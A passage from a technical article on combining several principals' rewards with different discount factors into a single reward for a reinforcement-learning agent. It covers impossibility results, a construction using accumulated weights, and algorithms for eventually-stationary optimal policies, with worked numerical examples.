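| Sensitivity | Dictatorship, in which the aggregate copies one principal's reward and discount factor |
| Independence of history | A weighted sum whose weights depend on what has happened |

A compromise discount factor is probably the most tempting option, since it keeps the problem in standard form, but it can contradict a preference that every member shares. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv give an example in *Collective dynamic choice*. One member of a group has a discount factor of 0 and cares only about the present, while another has a factor of 1 and cares about three periods equally. A planner uses the average, 0.5. The group can have 1 unit in each period or an uneven stream of, for example, 1.1,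 0.4 and 1.6 units. The impatient member prefers the uneven stream, by 1.1 to 1, and so does the patient one, by 3.1 to 3, but the planner prefers the even stream, by 1.75 to 1.70. If the uneven stream is 1, 0.5 and 1.5 instead, both members are indifferent, but the planner still prefers the even stream, by 1.75 to 1.625, which violates Pareto indifference.

An aggregate that is a weighted sum counting everyone cannot be both time consistent and independent of history. Halevy's result that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third explains why. Suppose an agent with one state is time consistent and time invariant, and on Monday it ranks two plans that would start on Tuesday. By time consistency, it will rank them the same way on Tuesday. By time invariance, it would also rank them that way on Monday if they started that day. Delaying both plans by a day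 therefore never changes their order, which is stationarity.

The summed values of work and play are not stationary, because delaying both by a day switches the preference from play to work. The agent therefore cannot be both time consistent and time invariant. It loses time consistency if it resets the weights every morning. An agent with a memory stays time consistent but ranks the same options differently on Tuesday than on Monday, so it is not time invariant.

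The principals' own preferences cannot determine which property the agent should keep, because each principal discounts at a constant rate and so has all three. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice is normative.

### Earlier results about consumption streams

Economists had found related conflicts in a simpler setting, where a group chooses a sequence of consumption levels and there are no states or random transitions. Jackson and Yariv give the example of a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, have identical tastes but discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They can have 10 units of satisfaction each today or 15 each tomorrow. The discounted totals are 20 and 19.5, so together they choose the 10. If both options are delayed by one day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they choose the 15.

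Their theorem that only a dictatorship can be both efficient and time-consistent covers weighted sums and also other rules, such as maximising the lowest individual value. The proof in the slides for *Collective dynamic choice* starts from a theorem by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that the collective must have a single constant discount factor. If no member has that factor, the discount sequences are linearly independent, so there are two streams that all members rank one way and the collective ranks the other way. The compromise factor of 0.5 failed for this reason.

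According to Millner and Heal, Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, so the theorem does not rule out weights that change over time.

Stéphane Zuber dealt with history more directly in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011). He showed that a social welfare function that respects the Pareto principle can be history independent and time consistent only if individual utilities are additive and the function is a linear combination of them. For the function to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. This last condition is the closest to Pitis's conclusion. Under Millner and Heal's definition, a history-independent ranking may still change with the date, so a group with different constant rates could be both history independent and time consistent if its ranking changed in this way.

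Jackson and Yariv point out that each person can have a separate consumption stream in Zuber's model, while their own model concerns decisions in which at least some consumption is common to all. A household robot is usually closer to the shared case, since Alice and Bob share a kitchen.

Pitis's theorem extends Jackson and Yariv's setting with actions, random transitions and discount factors that vary with state and action. It needs only Pareto indifference, where theirs requires respect for unanimous preferences, but it relies on expected utility. Jackson and Yariv's theorem involves no lotteries, although their definition of time consistency includes the condition that the group's ranking of two streams does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

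### Problems that escape

Unrestricted domain looks like the hardest axiom to justify. It requires an aggregation method that works for every conceivable pair of principals, but a designer whose robot serves Alice and Bob only needs a method that works for those two. The impossibility result can therefore be proved with a single pair for which aggregation fails, and that pair might have strange preferences.

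But the same two calculations also work for a fixed pair. Take any two policies the agent could follow after the action, and write $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for Alice's and Bob's gains from getting one instead of the other. The calculations agree only if

$$w_A(\gamma_A-\gamma_\Sigma)\Delta_A+w_B(\gamma_B-\gamma_\Sigma)\Delta_B=0.$$

This must hold for every pair of policies. When $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ differ, it can hold only if one principal never has anything at stake after the action, or if the ratio of $\Delta_A$ to $\Delta_B$ is fixed. A fixed ratio means that Alice and Bob rank all possible futures identically or in exactly opposite order. People with different discount factors rarely do this over a long future, because delaying a benefit changes how much it is worth to one relative to the other.

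A Markovian reward can sometimes represent the aggregate when the future is short. Suppose that after today's action only one choice remains, between outcomes X and Y. Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 and would gain 4 from X, while Bob has a factor of 0.5 and would lose 2. With weights of 1, the sum favours X by 2 when the choice comes, and by 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.6 a step earlier. An aggregate discount factor of 1.3 for today's action reconciles the two figures. The theorem requires a third policy that is not a mixture of the other two because, with only two, the ratio of Alice's gain to Bob's is fixed.

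Even then, a solution isn't guaranteed. Suppose Alice would gain 2 from X rather than Y, and Bob would lose 3. Y's summed value is higher by 1 at the time of the choice, but X's is higher by 0.3 one step earlier. No positive discount factor can produce both rankings.

A Markovian reward is enough for more problems if the designer cares only about the best policy and not about the full ranking. In the earlier variant where a day of work earns 0.6, a Markovian reward can produce the best plan, always working, but it misranks other plans. Suppose the agent has to take one day off in its first week. Taking off the first day reduces the summed value least, by 0.10, while taking off the seventh reduces it by 0.31. But under any Markovian reward that makes work the better action, with a fixed discount factor below 1, taking off the seventh day reduces the value least. This error doesn't affect an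 agent that always works, but it may affect one that is still learning or that can't work every day.

The theorem also rules out only an exact match and does not bound the error of an approximation. For discount factors of 0.990 and 0.991, the expression in the one-state proof is $AB$ times one millionth. That is not zero, but a single Markovian reward would closely approximate the aggregate over a few steps. Pitis lists measuring the inefficiency of Markovian representations as future work.

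Another way to restrict the domain is to require everyone to discount at the same rate. Harsanyi's theorem already assumes that the principals and the agent use the same probabilities, and a designer can defend this by replacing the principals' beliefs with better-informed ones. Pitis asks, but doesn't settle, whether there is also an "objective" time preference that the designer could impose in the same way. Imposing one would remove the impossibility, but the agent would then serve corrected versions of its principals, and someone would have to justify the correction. It is much harder to see how a discount factor could be objective than how a probability could, because observed frequencies can show that a probability is wrong and nothing comparable exists for impatience.

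### Objections to independence

Independence is the most debated of the expected-utility conditions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it with a coin toss in which heads gives you $r$ whatever you decide, and tails gives you your choice of $p$ or $q$. The coin has landed, but you haven't seen it. Your decision matters only if it landed tails, so it seems reasonable to choose as if it did, by picking whichever of $p$ and $q$ you prefer.

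The usual complaint is that this leaves no room for fairness. Suppose the robot has time for only one job, either Alice's or Bob's, and the aggregate is indifferent between the two. Independence then makes it indifferent between doing Alice's job outright and tossing a coin to choose whose job to do. Many people would prefer the coin, because it gives both Alice and Bob a chance.

Accepting this complaint does not make a Markovian reward adequate. An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum satisfies independence, whatever the reward is, so no Markovian reward can express a strict preference for the coin or represent any other aggregate that violates independence. If an aggregate satisfies independence and the other axioms, the theorem applies to it. Pitis observes that the standard reinforcement-learning model is more restrictive than the axioms require.

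The principals themselves might violate expected utility, as real people often do. Zuber later tried to extend Harsanyi's theorem to a wide class of preferences that includes many of the alternatives to expected utility, but found another impossibility, except where all the individuals and the decision-maker maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. At least for that class, weakening the assumption about the principals makes them harder to combine.

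The fair coin also creates a problem after the toss. Suppose Alice wins. Before the robot starts her job, it still has the same two jobs available and still prefers a coin toss to either of them. If its ranking depends only on the current state, and the state does not record the toss, it will keep tossing the coin instead of starting either job. To act on the result, it has to remember that it has already tossed the coin.

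## Adding accumulated weights to the state

An agent whose principals differ in patience has to remember how much weight each principal currently has, much as the robot has to remember its coin toss. In a possibility theorem, Pitis proved that if the aggregate preference may depend on history, it can satisfy expected utility, time consistency and Pareto indifference at every point, provided each principal's own preferences satisfy the first two. The aggregate is still a weighted sum of the principals' values, but the weights change as the agent acts.

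### The update rule

Suppose an agent is about to take action $a$ in state $s$ and ranks its plans by the weighted sum of its principals' values. Each principal's value consists of a reward for the action and a discounted value for what follows, so the sum splits in the same way:

$$\sum_i w_iV_i(s,a\Pi)=\sum_i w_iR_i(s,a)+\sum_i w_i\gamma_i(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s',\Pi)\big].$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the policy $\Pi$ the agent follows afterwards. So only the second sum, which weights principal $i$'s value by $w_i\gamma_i(s,a)$, affects how the agent ranks its possible continuations.

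Time consistency requires the agent to rank the continuations the same way after it has acted. From then on it must therefore use the weights $w_i\gamma_i(s,a)$, or those weights multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every principal. Writing that number as $1/\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$ gives the update

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i(s,a)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is principal $i$'s accumulated weight, which starts at 1, and the principal's total weight at any moment is $w_iy_i$. This is the only time-consistent update, up to the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$, unless the principals' values are so closely related that different weights produce the same ranking.

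The update removes the contradiction in the impossibility proof. In that proof, Bob's gain of 1 counted for $w_B\gamma_B$ in one calculation and $w_B\gamma_\Sigma$ in the other, which forced $\gamma_B = \gamma_\Sigma$. With the update, Bob's weight after the action is $w_B\gamma_B/\gamma_\Sigma$. Discounting this by $\gamma_\Sigma$ gives $w_B\gamma_B$, so the two calculations agree whatever Bob's discount factor is. The same holds for Alice.

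### Building the reward

The designer can turn the update into a reward as follows:

1. Choose an aggregation weight $w_i$ for each principal and set every $y_i$ to 1.
2. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, pay it $\sum_i w_iy_iR_i(s,a)$.
3. Multiply each $y_i$ by $\gamma_i(s,a)$ and divide it by $\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$.
4. Discount everything that follows by $\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$, and go back to step 2.

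The agent has to see the accumulated weights as well as the original state, because its reward depends on both. Together they form the augmented state.

To prove that this reward adds up to the original weighted sum, follow one trajectory. By step $t$, principal $i$'s accumulated weight is the product of all the ratios so far:

$$y_{i,t}=\prod_{k<t}\frac{\gamma_i(s_k,a_k)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s_k,a_k)}.$$

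The agent discounts its reward at step $t$ by the product of the aggregate discount factors up to that point. This product cancels the denominators:

$$\Big[\prod_{k<t}\gamma_\Sigma(s_k,a_k)\Big]\sum_i w_iy_{i,t}R_i(s_t,a_t)=\sum_i w_i\Big[\prod_{k<t}\gamma_i(s_k,a_k)\Big]R_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The right-hand side is what step $t$ contributes to the weighted sum when each principal discounts at its own rate. Summing over steps shows that the two totals are equal on every trajectory, and taking expectations shows that they are equal for every policy, including policies that use the whole history. The constructed reward therefore ranks all policies, good or bad, in the same order as the weighted sum. The proof requires only that $\gamma_\Sigma$ is positive and that each principal's discounted sum converges.

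If all the principals have the same discount factor and the designer uses it as $\gamma_\Sigma$, every $y_i$ stays at 1 and the reward reduces to a weighted sum of the principals' rewards. If a principal's discount factor is 0 for some action, its accumulated weight drops to 0 and stays there, which is correct because rewards after that action don't count for that principal in the original sum.

### Work and play again

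The agent put off work forever because it reset its weights every morning. If it instead carries them forward with an aggregate discount factor of 0.9, the work objective's accumulated weight stays at 1, because that objective's own discount factor is also 0.9. The play objective's weight shrinks, since it is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day.

| Step | Accumulated weight of play objective | Accumulated weight of work objective | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
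| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.300 |

Playing gives a higher reward than working on the first day and a lower one on every later day, so the agent plays once and then works. This plan is worth 3.20 when valued from the first morning, as before.

On the second morning the agent compares its plan with taking another day off. Working forever is now worth 3.00, and playing once more before working is worth 0.278 + 2.70 = 2.978, so the agent goes to work. The difference is 0.022, or 0.02 when discounted by one day. This matches the gap between 3.20 and 3.18 that the agent saw on the first morning, so the two comparisons agree once discounting is applied.

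With this update, a single mistake doesn't restart the cycle of procrastination. If the agent accidentally plays on the second day, the weights still update, and on the third morning the reward for a day of play is only 0.154.

In the hotel example, the original state also changes when the owners renovate. With an aggregate discount factor of 2/3, the patient owner's accumulated weight stays at 1 and the impatient owner's halves every year. The next table shows the weighted gain over never renovating, in millions of dollars, that the owners would calculate each year if they had not yet renovated.

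| Year | Impatient owner's accumulated weight | Gain from renovating now | Gain from the best later date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −0.500 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.125 |

The owners wait in years 0 and 1 and renovate in year 2, as they first planned. By then the patient owner's gain of 2 million counts in full, but the impatient owner's loss of 2.5 million counts for only 0.625 million.

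### When a step count is enough

If every discount factor is fixed, the accumulated weights depend only on how many steps have passed:

$$y_{i,t}=\left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}\right)^{t}.$$

The agent can then store a single whole number, however many principals it serves, and calculate the weights from it.

Operations researchers knew this version well before Pitis's paper. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz reduce a sum of differently discounted rewards to an ordinary discounted problem by adding a step count to the state. Carmon (2007) gives the details in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a student project report at the Technion. The reduction uses the largest factor, $\beta_1$, as the aggregate discount factor and multiplies the reward from source $k$ at step $n$ by $(\beta_k/\beta_1)^n$. The actions and the transition probabilities between the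 original states don't change, so the agent can choose from the same policies, and each policy has the same value in both problems.

The augmented problem is an ordinary discounted one, so it has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the augmented state. In terms of the original state, this is a counting policy. The hotel owners therefore gain nothing by choosing a renovation date at random once they can count the years.

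Carmon's equality holds only if the count starts at 0. If a technician restarts the work-and-play agent and the count goes back to 0, the agent takes another day off. If the count starts at 1, the agent never plays at all. The starting count matters because the agent has given up time invariance to stay time consistent, a tradeoff that Millner and Heal identified for groups.

A step count can also handle some principals who do not discount at a constant rate. Carmon allows any discount function of the form $\beta^n g(n)$, where $\beta$ is below 1 and $g$ is bounded, and includes $g(n)$ in the reward. One example is the sequence $1, \delta\beta, \delta\beta^2, \dots$, which economists use to model a special preference for the present. A hyperbolic function such as $1/(1+n)$ does not fit this form because it eventually shrinks more slowly than any such $\beta^n$, so the factor $g(n)$ in the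 reward would grow without limit.

### When the path matters

A step count is not enough if the discount factors depend on what the agent does. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 after either of two actions, $a$ and $b$, while Bob's is 0.9 after $a$ and 0.5 after $b$. Both principals have an aggregation weight of 1, and the aggregate discount factor is 0.9. Alice's accumulated weight is then always 1, but Bob's depends on which actions the agent has taken.

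| Actions so far | Bob's accumulated weight |
| --- | --- |
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.556 |
| $a$, $a$ | 1 |
| $a$, $b$ or $b$, $a$ | 0.556 |
| $b$, $b$ | 0.309 |

Now suppose that after one action the agent must choose between a job worth 2 to Alice and a job worth 3 to Bob. If it took $a$, it should choose Bob's job, since 3 is more than 2. If it took $b$, Bob's job counts for only 1.67, so it should choose Alice's. The right choice depends on the earlier action, even though the state and the step count are the same in both cases.

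In a deterministic world, an agent that follows one fixed plan always knows which actions it took, so it could carry out the best plan with only a step count. The path matters to its behaviour when chance or exploration can lead it to the same state by different routes. The reward must depend on the path in both cases, because it also determines the values of plans that the agent does not choose.

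The agent can forget most of its history because the accumulated weights are products, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. After 20 steps with two actions, there are 1,048,576 possible action sequences, but Bob's weight has only 21 possible values, one for each number of times the agent could have taken $b$. Pitis's construction adds only one number per principal to the state. Storing whole histories would take more memory at every step, and a learning agent would almost never encounter the same history twice.

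The designer can avoid storing one of these numbers by setting $\gamma_\Sigma$ to one principal's discount factor. That principal's accumulated weight is then always 1, so with two principals the agent stores only one extra number.

A single principal never requires this kind of memory, even if its discount factor varies. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an agent with one reward and a state-dependent discount factor can use a constant factor instead if we add one state. The agent can never leave the added state and earns nothing there. Suppose the constant factor is 0.9 but the factor in some state should be 0.45. The agent then moves from that state to the added state with probability 1/2, which halves the value of everything that follows.

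This method fails for two principals because the move ends both principals' rewards at once. It reduces both discount factors by the same proportion, so it cannot give Alice a factor of 0.9 and Bob a factor of 0.5. The agent has to track each principal's accumulated weight separately.

Accumulated weights are easy to maintain once the agent is in use, because they depend on the discount factors and on the states and actions so far, all of which are available to the agent. If its policy is fixed, the agent does not have to observe rewards after training.

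That is an advantage over another common kind of augmented state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) considers agents whose objectives share a discount factor but combine nonlinearly, for example by taking the lower of two totals. In its example, a first action gives a reward of 4 to one of two objectives at random, and the agent then chooses which objective receives another 4. An agent that remembers the first reward can always bring both totals to 4, while one that sees only the current state leaves one total at 0 half the time, so its lower total averages 2.

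Such an agent has to store the rewards it has received, so it needs a reward signal for as long as it operates. Vamplew and Foale point out that this may be impractical for a robot whose training rewards came from thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that its owner does not have. A robot with linear aggregation and accumulated weights does not need these instruments.

### Choosing the aggregate discount factor

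The possibility theorem does not fix the value of $\gamma_\Sigma$. It appears once in the discounting and once in the denominator of the update, so the two occurrences cancel. A designer may use any positive value, and may vary it with the state, the action or the accumulated weights.

The table shows what the work-and-play agent earns at the first three steps under four choices. In the last row, the designer starts each aggregation weight at 0.5 instead of 1 and keeps the sum of the two total weights at 1.

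| Aggregate discount factor | Reward for playing, steps 0, 1, 2 | Reward for working, steps 0, 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, the highest individual factor | 0.500, 0.278, 0.154 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.300, 0.270, 0.243 |
| 0.5, the lowest individual factor | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0.300, 0.540, 0.972 |
| Normalised weights | 0.250, 0.179, 0.118 | 0.150, 0.193, 0.229 |

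The values differ between rows, but in every row the reward for working is 0.6 times the reward for playing at step 0, 1.08 times at step 1 and 1.94 times at step 2. With its matching discount factor, each row gives the same ranking of plans. The values in the last row are all half as large because the starting weights are half as large.

Lattimore and Hutter proved a similar result for a single reward and an agent whose discount function changes with its age. The agent is time consistent in all environments exactly when each later discount function, from the current date onward, is a rescaled copy of the first. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so their order doesn't change. The aggregate discount factor rescales values in the same way here, and it also preserves the order of plans because it applies equally to all principals.

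The choice of factor does change comparisons between different histories. On the first morning, working forever is worth 3.00 in each of the first three rows. On the second morning, it is worth 3.00 with a factor of 0.9, 2.70 with a factor of 1 and 5.40 with a factor of 0.5. So whether the agent's prospects have improved overnight depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. This doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because it never has to choose between the two mornings.

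The same caution applies when actions $a$ and $b$ lead to different accumulated weights. Before comparing the actions, the agent must multiply the value after each one by that action's aggregate discount factor and add the immediate reward. A designer who reads the raw values as a measure of how well the principals are doing will draw the wrong conclusion.

In practice, the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ affects how large the accumulated weights can become. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the highest individual factor, no weight ever exceeds 1, so the combined reward stays bounded if the principals' own rewards are. With fixed factors, the most patient principal's weight stays at 1 and the others fade towards 0. The highest factor is therefore the most convenient choice in most cases.

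With a factor of 1, the accumulated weight $y_i$ is the full discount that principal $i$ applies to the present step as seen from the start. Lattimore and Hutter mention that a discount factor $\gamma$ can represent an agent that dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. Similarly, if each principal loses interest with probability $1-\gamma_i$ at each step and the agent never learns who has done so, $y_i$ is the probability that principal $i$ is still interested.

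Work on risk-sensitive control uses the same technique for a different purpose. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) adds to the state a running discount factor for each component of the cost, and multiplies it by that component's discount factor at each step. The method applies a utility function to the accumulated costs at the end, so it has to store those as well.

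With a factor of 1, all the weights shrink toward zero. After 1,000 steps the work objective's weight is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $1.7\times10^{-46}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, which leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes. With a factor of 0.5, the work objective's weight instead grows too large, multiplying by 1.8 each day and exceeding $10^{25}$ after 100 days.

Dividing by the highest individual factor can still make all the accumulated weights shrink toward zero if different principals are the most patient after different actions. Suppose Alice's factor is 0.9 after $a$ and 0.5 after $b$, and Bob's are the other way round. If we divide by 0.9 at every step, alternating between the two actions multiplies both weights by about 0.556 every two steps, so both approach zero even though their ratio is the same after each pair of steps.

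Normalising the weights prevents this. If they add up to 1 before each step, they will add up to 1 after it when $\gamma_\Sigma$ is the average of the individual factors, with the current weights as the proportions:

$$\gamma_\Sigma=\sum_i w_iy_i\,\gamma_i .$$

In the work-and-play example, the first aggregate factor is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. The weights then shift to 0.357 for play and 0.643 for work, which gives a factor of 0.757 at the next step. The next two factors are 0.806 and 0.841, and later ones keep rising towards 0.9. The agent becomes more patient as the impatient objective loses weight, much as the hotel owners' combined factor rose from 0.50 towards 2/3.

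This average preserves each principal's original discounting exactly because the principals' weights change as well. The compromise discount factor that failed earlier replaced the principals' own factors without changing their weights.

Normalising by the sum of the discounted weights does not work if some weights are negative, because the sum can change sign. Suppose a designer gives an ordinary principal a weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a sociopath a weight of −0.4 and a factor of 0.9. The sum is 0.6 at the start, 0.14 after one step and −0.074 after two. Dividing by the negative sum would reverse the agent's whole ranking. The designer can avoid this by adding up the absolute values of the discounted weights instead.

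### Does a larger state make the problem disappear?

One could object that the new reward is Markovian, since it depends only on the augmented state and the action. If choosing a suitable state is enough, perhaps combining the principals into one Markovian reward was never impossible.

The first part of the objection is correct. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the conditions for turning a problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent Markov decision process. Each original state needs a version with an empty history, where the agent can start. Each transition must keep its original probability and lead to a single new version of the next state. The reward for the enlarged state must equal the reward that the history would have earned. The accumulated weights meet these conditions if the history includes actions as well as states, because they all start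 at 1, their update is deterministic, and the reward is correct by construction.

Some sufficient state always exists, since the complete history is one. The impossibility theorem applies only to the state description used to define Alice's and Bob's own rewards. It shows that, with this description, an agent serving both of them needs memory, even though an agent serving either one alone does not.

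*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* presents algorithms that determine whether any Markovian reward can express a given task in a given environment, and suggests that a negative answer may mean the state description is insufficient. Pitis's result gives a negative answer for a class of tasks, and the possibility theorem supplies the missing variables. Bacchus and colleagues warn that finding a small set of such variables usually takes considerable cleverness, and they developed an algorithm to construct them from logical formulas about the past. When the principals have different discount factors, the designer can take the variables directly from the update rule.

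The accumulated weights are unusual state variables because neither Alice nor Bob cares about them. If the robot's memory of the weights were altered but its future behaviour stayed the same, both would value that future exactly as before. By contrast, the office robot that had to remember an open coffee order was tracking a fact that mattered to the person who ordered it.

The axioms therefore still conflict in the larger state. Suppose the work-and-play agent will play forever. The accumulated weights on play and work are 1 and 1 on the first morning, and 0.556 and 1 on the second. In both cases, the play objective gives playing forever a value of 1.00 and the work objective gives it 0, so both objectives are indifferent between the two augmented states. The aggregate, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives it a value of 1.00 in the first state and 0.556 in the second, which violates Pareto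 indifference.

No other choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ fixes this for all futures. Endless play is worth the same on both mornings only if the aggregate discount factor is 0.5, but working forever would then be worth 3.00 on the first morning and 5.40 on the second. Making each future worth the same on both mornings would require one factor that matches both objectives, the same requirement that made a Markovian reward impossible in the original state.

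The construction satisfies Pareto indifference among plans that start from the same history, but not between plans that start from different histories. This does not matter for an agent that can only choose what to do next. However, the initial weights govern the agent for as long as it runs, and the less patient principals count for less and less, unless the designer resets the weights or mixes in new ones.

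## Computing the best policy when the model is known

Adding a step count to the state turns the principals' combined problem into an ordinary one, but the count never stops rising, so the new problem has infinitely many states and no computer can list them all. Feinberg and Shwartz avoided this difficulty in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), 29 years before Pitis published the impossibility theorem. Their intended applications were investments, production and projects of different lengths. In a factory, for example, one cost may fall as workers gain experience, while another falls at an unrelated rate as components get cheaper. Although they did not have disagreeing principals in mind, the mathematics is the same, because both problems involve a sum of discounted rewards, each with its own fixed discount factor.

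They showed that even with finitely many states and actions, the best stationary policy can be worse than the optimal policy, even if it randomises. In the work-and-play example the gap is 0.20. But every such finite problem has an optimal policy that is N-stationary, meaning a counting policy that does not depend on the step count from step $N$ onward. The agent's counter can therefore stop at $N$.

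### Why the agent can stop counting

We multiply each principal's rewards by its aggregation weight, merge principals who share a discount factor, and number them in decreasing order of discount factor, starting with $\gamma_1$. With $\gamma_1$ as the aggregate discount factor, each other principal's accumulated weight after $n$ steps is $(\gamma_k/\gamma_1)^n$, which shrinks towards zero. After enough steps, the others' total possible gain is worth less than the smallest loss a mistake could cause the most patient principal.

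Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, set out the algorithm that follows from this:

1. Solve the ordinary problem for the most patient principal alone. In each state, keep only the actions that are optimal for that principal.
2. Find the smallest mistake, $\varepsilon_1$. This is the least that the principal can lose by taking one discarded action and behaving optimally afterwards.
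3. For every other principal $k$, find the difference between the best and worst values it could get from each state, and call the largest difference $D_k$.
4. Find the first step $N_1$ at which the others' combined stakes fall below the smallest mistake:

$$\varepsilon_1>\sum_{k\ge 2}\left(\frac{\gamma_k}{\gamma_1}\right)^{N_1}D_k .$$

5. If some state still has several actions left, repeat the process with the next most patient principal, using only those actions.
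6. Choose a stationary policy from the actions that remain and use it from the last of these steps, $N$, onward. Then work backward from step $N-1$ to step 0, choosing the best action in each state at each step.

To see why the bound in step 4 works, suppose that an optimal policy took a discarded action at some step $m \ge N_1$. Replacing the rest of that policy with one that is optimal for the most patient principal would gain that principal at least $\varepsilon_1$. The others would lose at most their $D_k$, and by step $m$ those losses carry so little weight that they add up to less than $\varepsilon_1$. The replacement would therefore raise the total, which contradicts the policy's optimality.

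So the most patient principal determines the eventual policy, however small its aggregation weight. A smaller weight makes $\varepsilon_1$ smaller and $N_1$ later, but doesn't change the policy after $N_1$. If the weight is negative, as it might be for a sociopath, the eventual policy is the one this principal likes least.

### Breaking ties

Step 5 matters when the most patient principal is indifferent between two actions. Carmon gives rewards that produce such a tie. The agent earns 6 per step while it stays where it is, nothing on the step when it moves, and 8 on every later step. Suppose two principals both receive these rewards, with discount factors of 0.75 and 0.25. For the patient principal, staying forever and moving at once are each worth 24, so the first round keeps both actions. For the impatient principal, staying is worth 8 and moving is worth 2.67, so the second round eliminates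 moving.

A programmer might avoid the second round by changing the patient principal's factor very slightly. Such ties are rare. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate the known result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with a constant set of optimal policies. Moving the factor off a boundary between two intervals therefore removes the tie.

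The drawback, as Carmon points out, is that a tiny change leaves a tiny mistake. If the factor in this example becomes 0.751, moving is better for the patient principal, the smallest mistake is 0.008 and $N_1$ is 6. At 0.75001, $N_1$ is 11, and at 0.7500001 it is 15. The bound $N_1$ grows without limit as the change shrinks, though slowly in this case. The change also makes the agent eventually move, whereas under the original factors it stays forever.

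The rounds have to go by discount factor, not by principal, because a principal whose discount function always stays above another's may still not decide the eventual policy. Carmon had expected that it would, even if neither principal discounted at a constant rate, but a counterexample shows otherwise. Let the first principal multiply a reward $n$ steps away by the average of $0.75^n$ and $0.25^n$, and let a second principal, with a factor of 0.25, receive 100 per step after the move. Alone, the first principal would eventually want the agent to stay, because staying and moving are worth the same under the 0.75 part of its discounting, and staying is worth more under the 0.25 part. But that preference fades at the same rate as the second principal's much stronger preference for moving, so the agent should move.

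### Guarantees, and problems with no last count

A designer may want to guarantee one principal a minimum reward while maximising another's. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), also by Feinberg and Shwartz, covers this case. If at least one policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step it may have to randomise, but it uses at most as many extra actions as there are constraints.

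Suppose the value to the play objective must be at least 0.6, and the agent otherwise maximises the value to the work objective. Playing early loses the least work value per unit of play value gained. The agent should therefore play on the first day, which provides 0.5, play on the second day with probability 0.4, which provides the remaining 0.1, and always work from the third day. This policy has one randomised choice because there is one constraint, and its value to the work objective is 2.592.

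The agent can stop counting steps only because a single discount factor eventually dominates. Carmon and Shwartz describe a principal whose discount weights always decrease, even though every sixth step, starting with the first, counts double. From its home state, the agent can make a two-step trip for a reward of 3 or a four-step trip for a reward of 4, and it collects the reward as it leaves. With an underlying discount factor of 0.45, always taking the long trip is worth 8.17 and always taking the short one is worth 6.79. Alternating between them, so that the agent leaves on a long trip at every double step, is worth 8.19. No N-stationary policy is optimal here, because the agent always has to know where it is in the six-step cycle.

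The problem must also have finitely many states and actions. Otherwise, mistakes may be arbitrarily small, so there may be no step at which the bound takes effect. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) reports the same pattern for an agent that cares about risk as well as average reward. An eventually stationary policy is optimal when the state space is finite, but there may be no optimal policy of this kind when it is infinite.

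### Measuring each departure from the eventual policy

Bahmani and colleagues arrived at the same kind of policy in May 2026, without citing this earlier work. They add a sharper way to decide when to stop counting and an analysis of how much computation the problem needs.

Their algorithm begins in the same way, by solving for the most patient principal and letting the others break ties in order of patience. This gives an eventual policy, and $V_i(s)$ is its value to principal $i$ from state $s$. The algorithm then calculates what each principal would gain or lose if the agent took some action $a$ once and went back to the eventual policy:

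$$\Delta_i(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big]-V_i(s).$$

The paper calls this the payoff difference. If the agent takes the action at step $j$, the difference counts for $\gamma_i^{\,j}\Delta_i(s,a)$ from the start.

The total value of any policy is the value of the eventual policy plus all the payoff differences along the way:

$$\sum_i V_i(s_0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}\sum_i\gamma_i^{\,j}\,\Delta_i(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

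This holds because each step adds the discounted value of the next state and the following step subtracts it. Only the rewards remain, minus the value of the starting state, which the first term adds back. To maximise the total, the agent therefore has to maximise the sum of the payoff differences. Once no action has a positive combined difference, it should follow the eventual policy.

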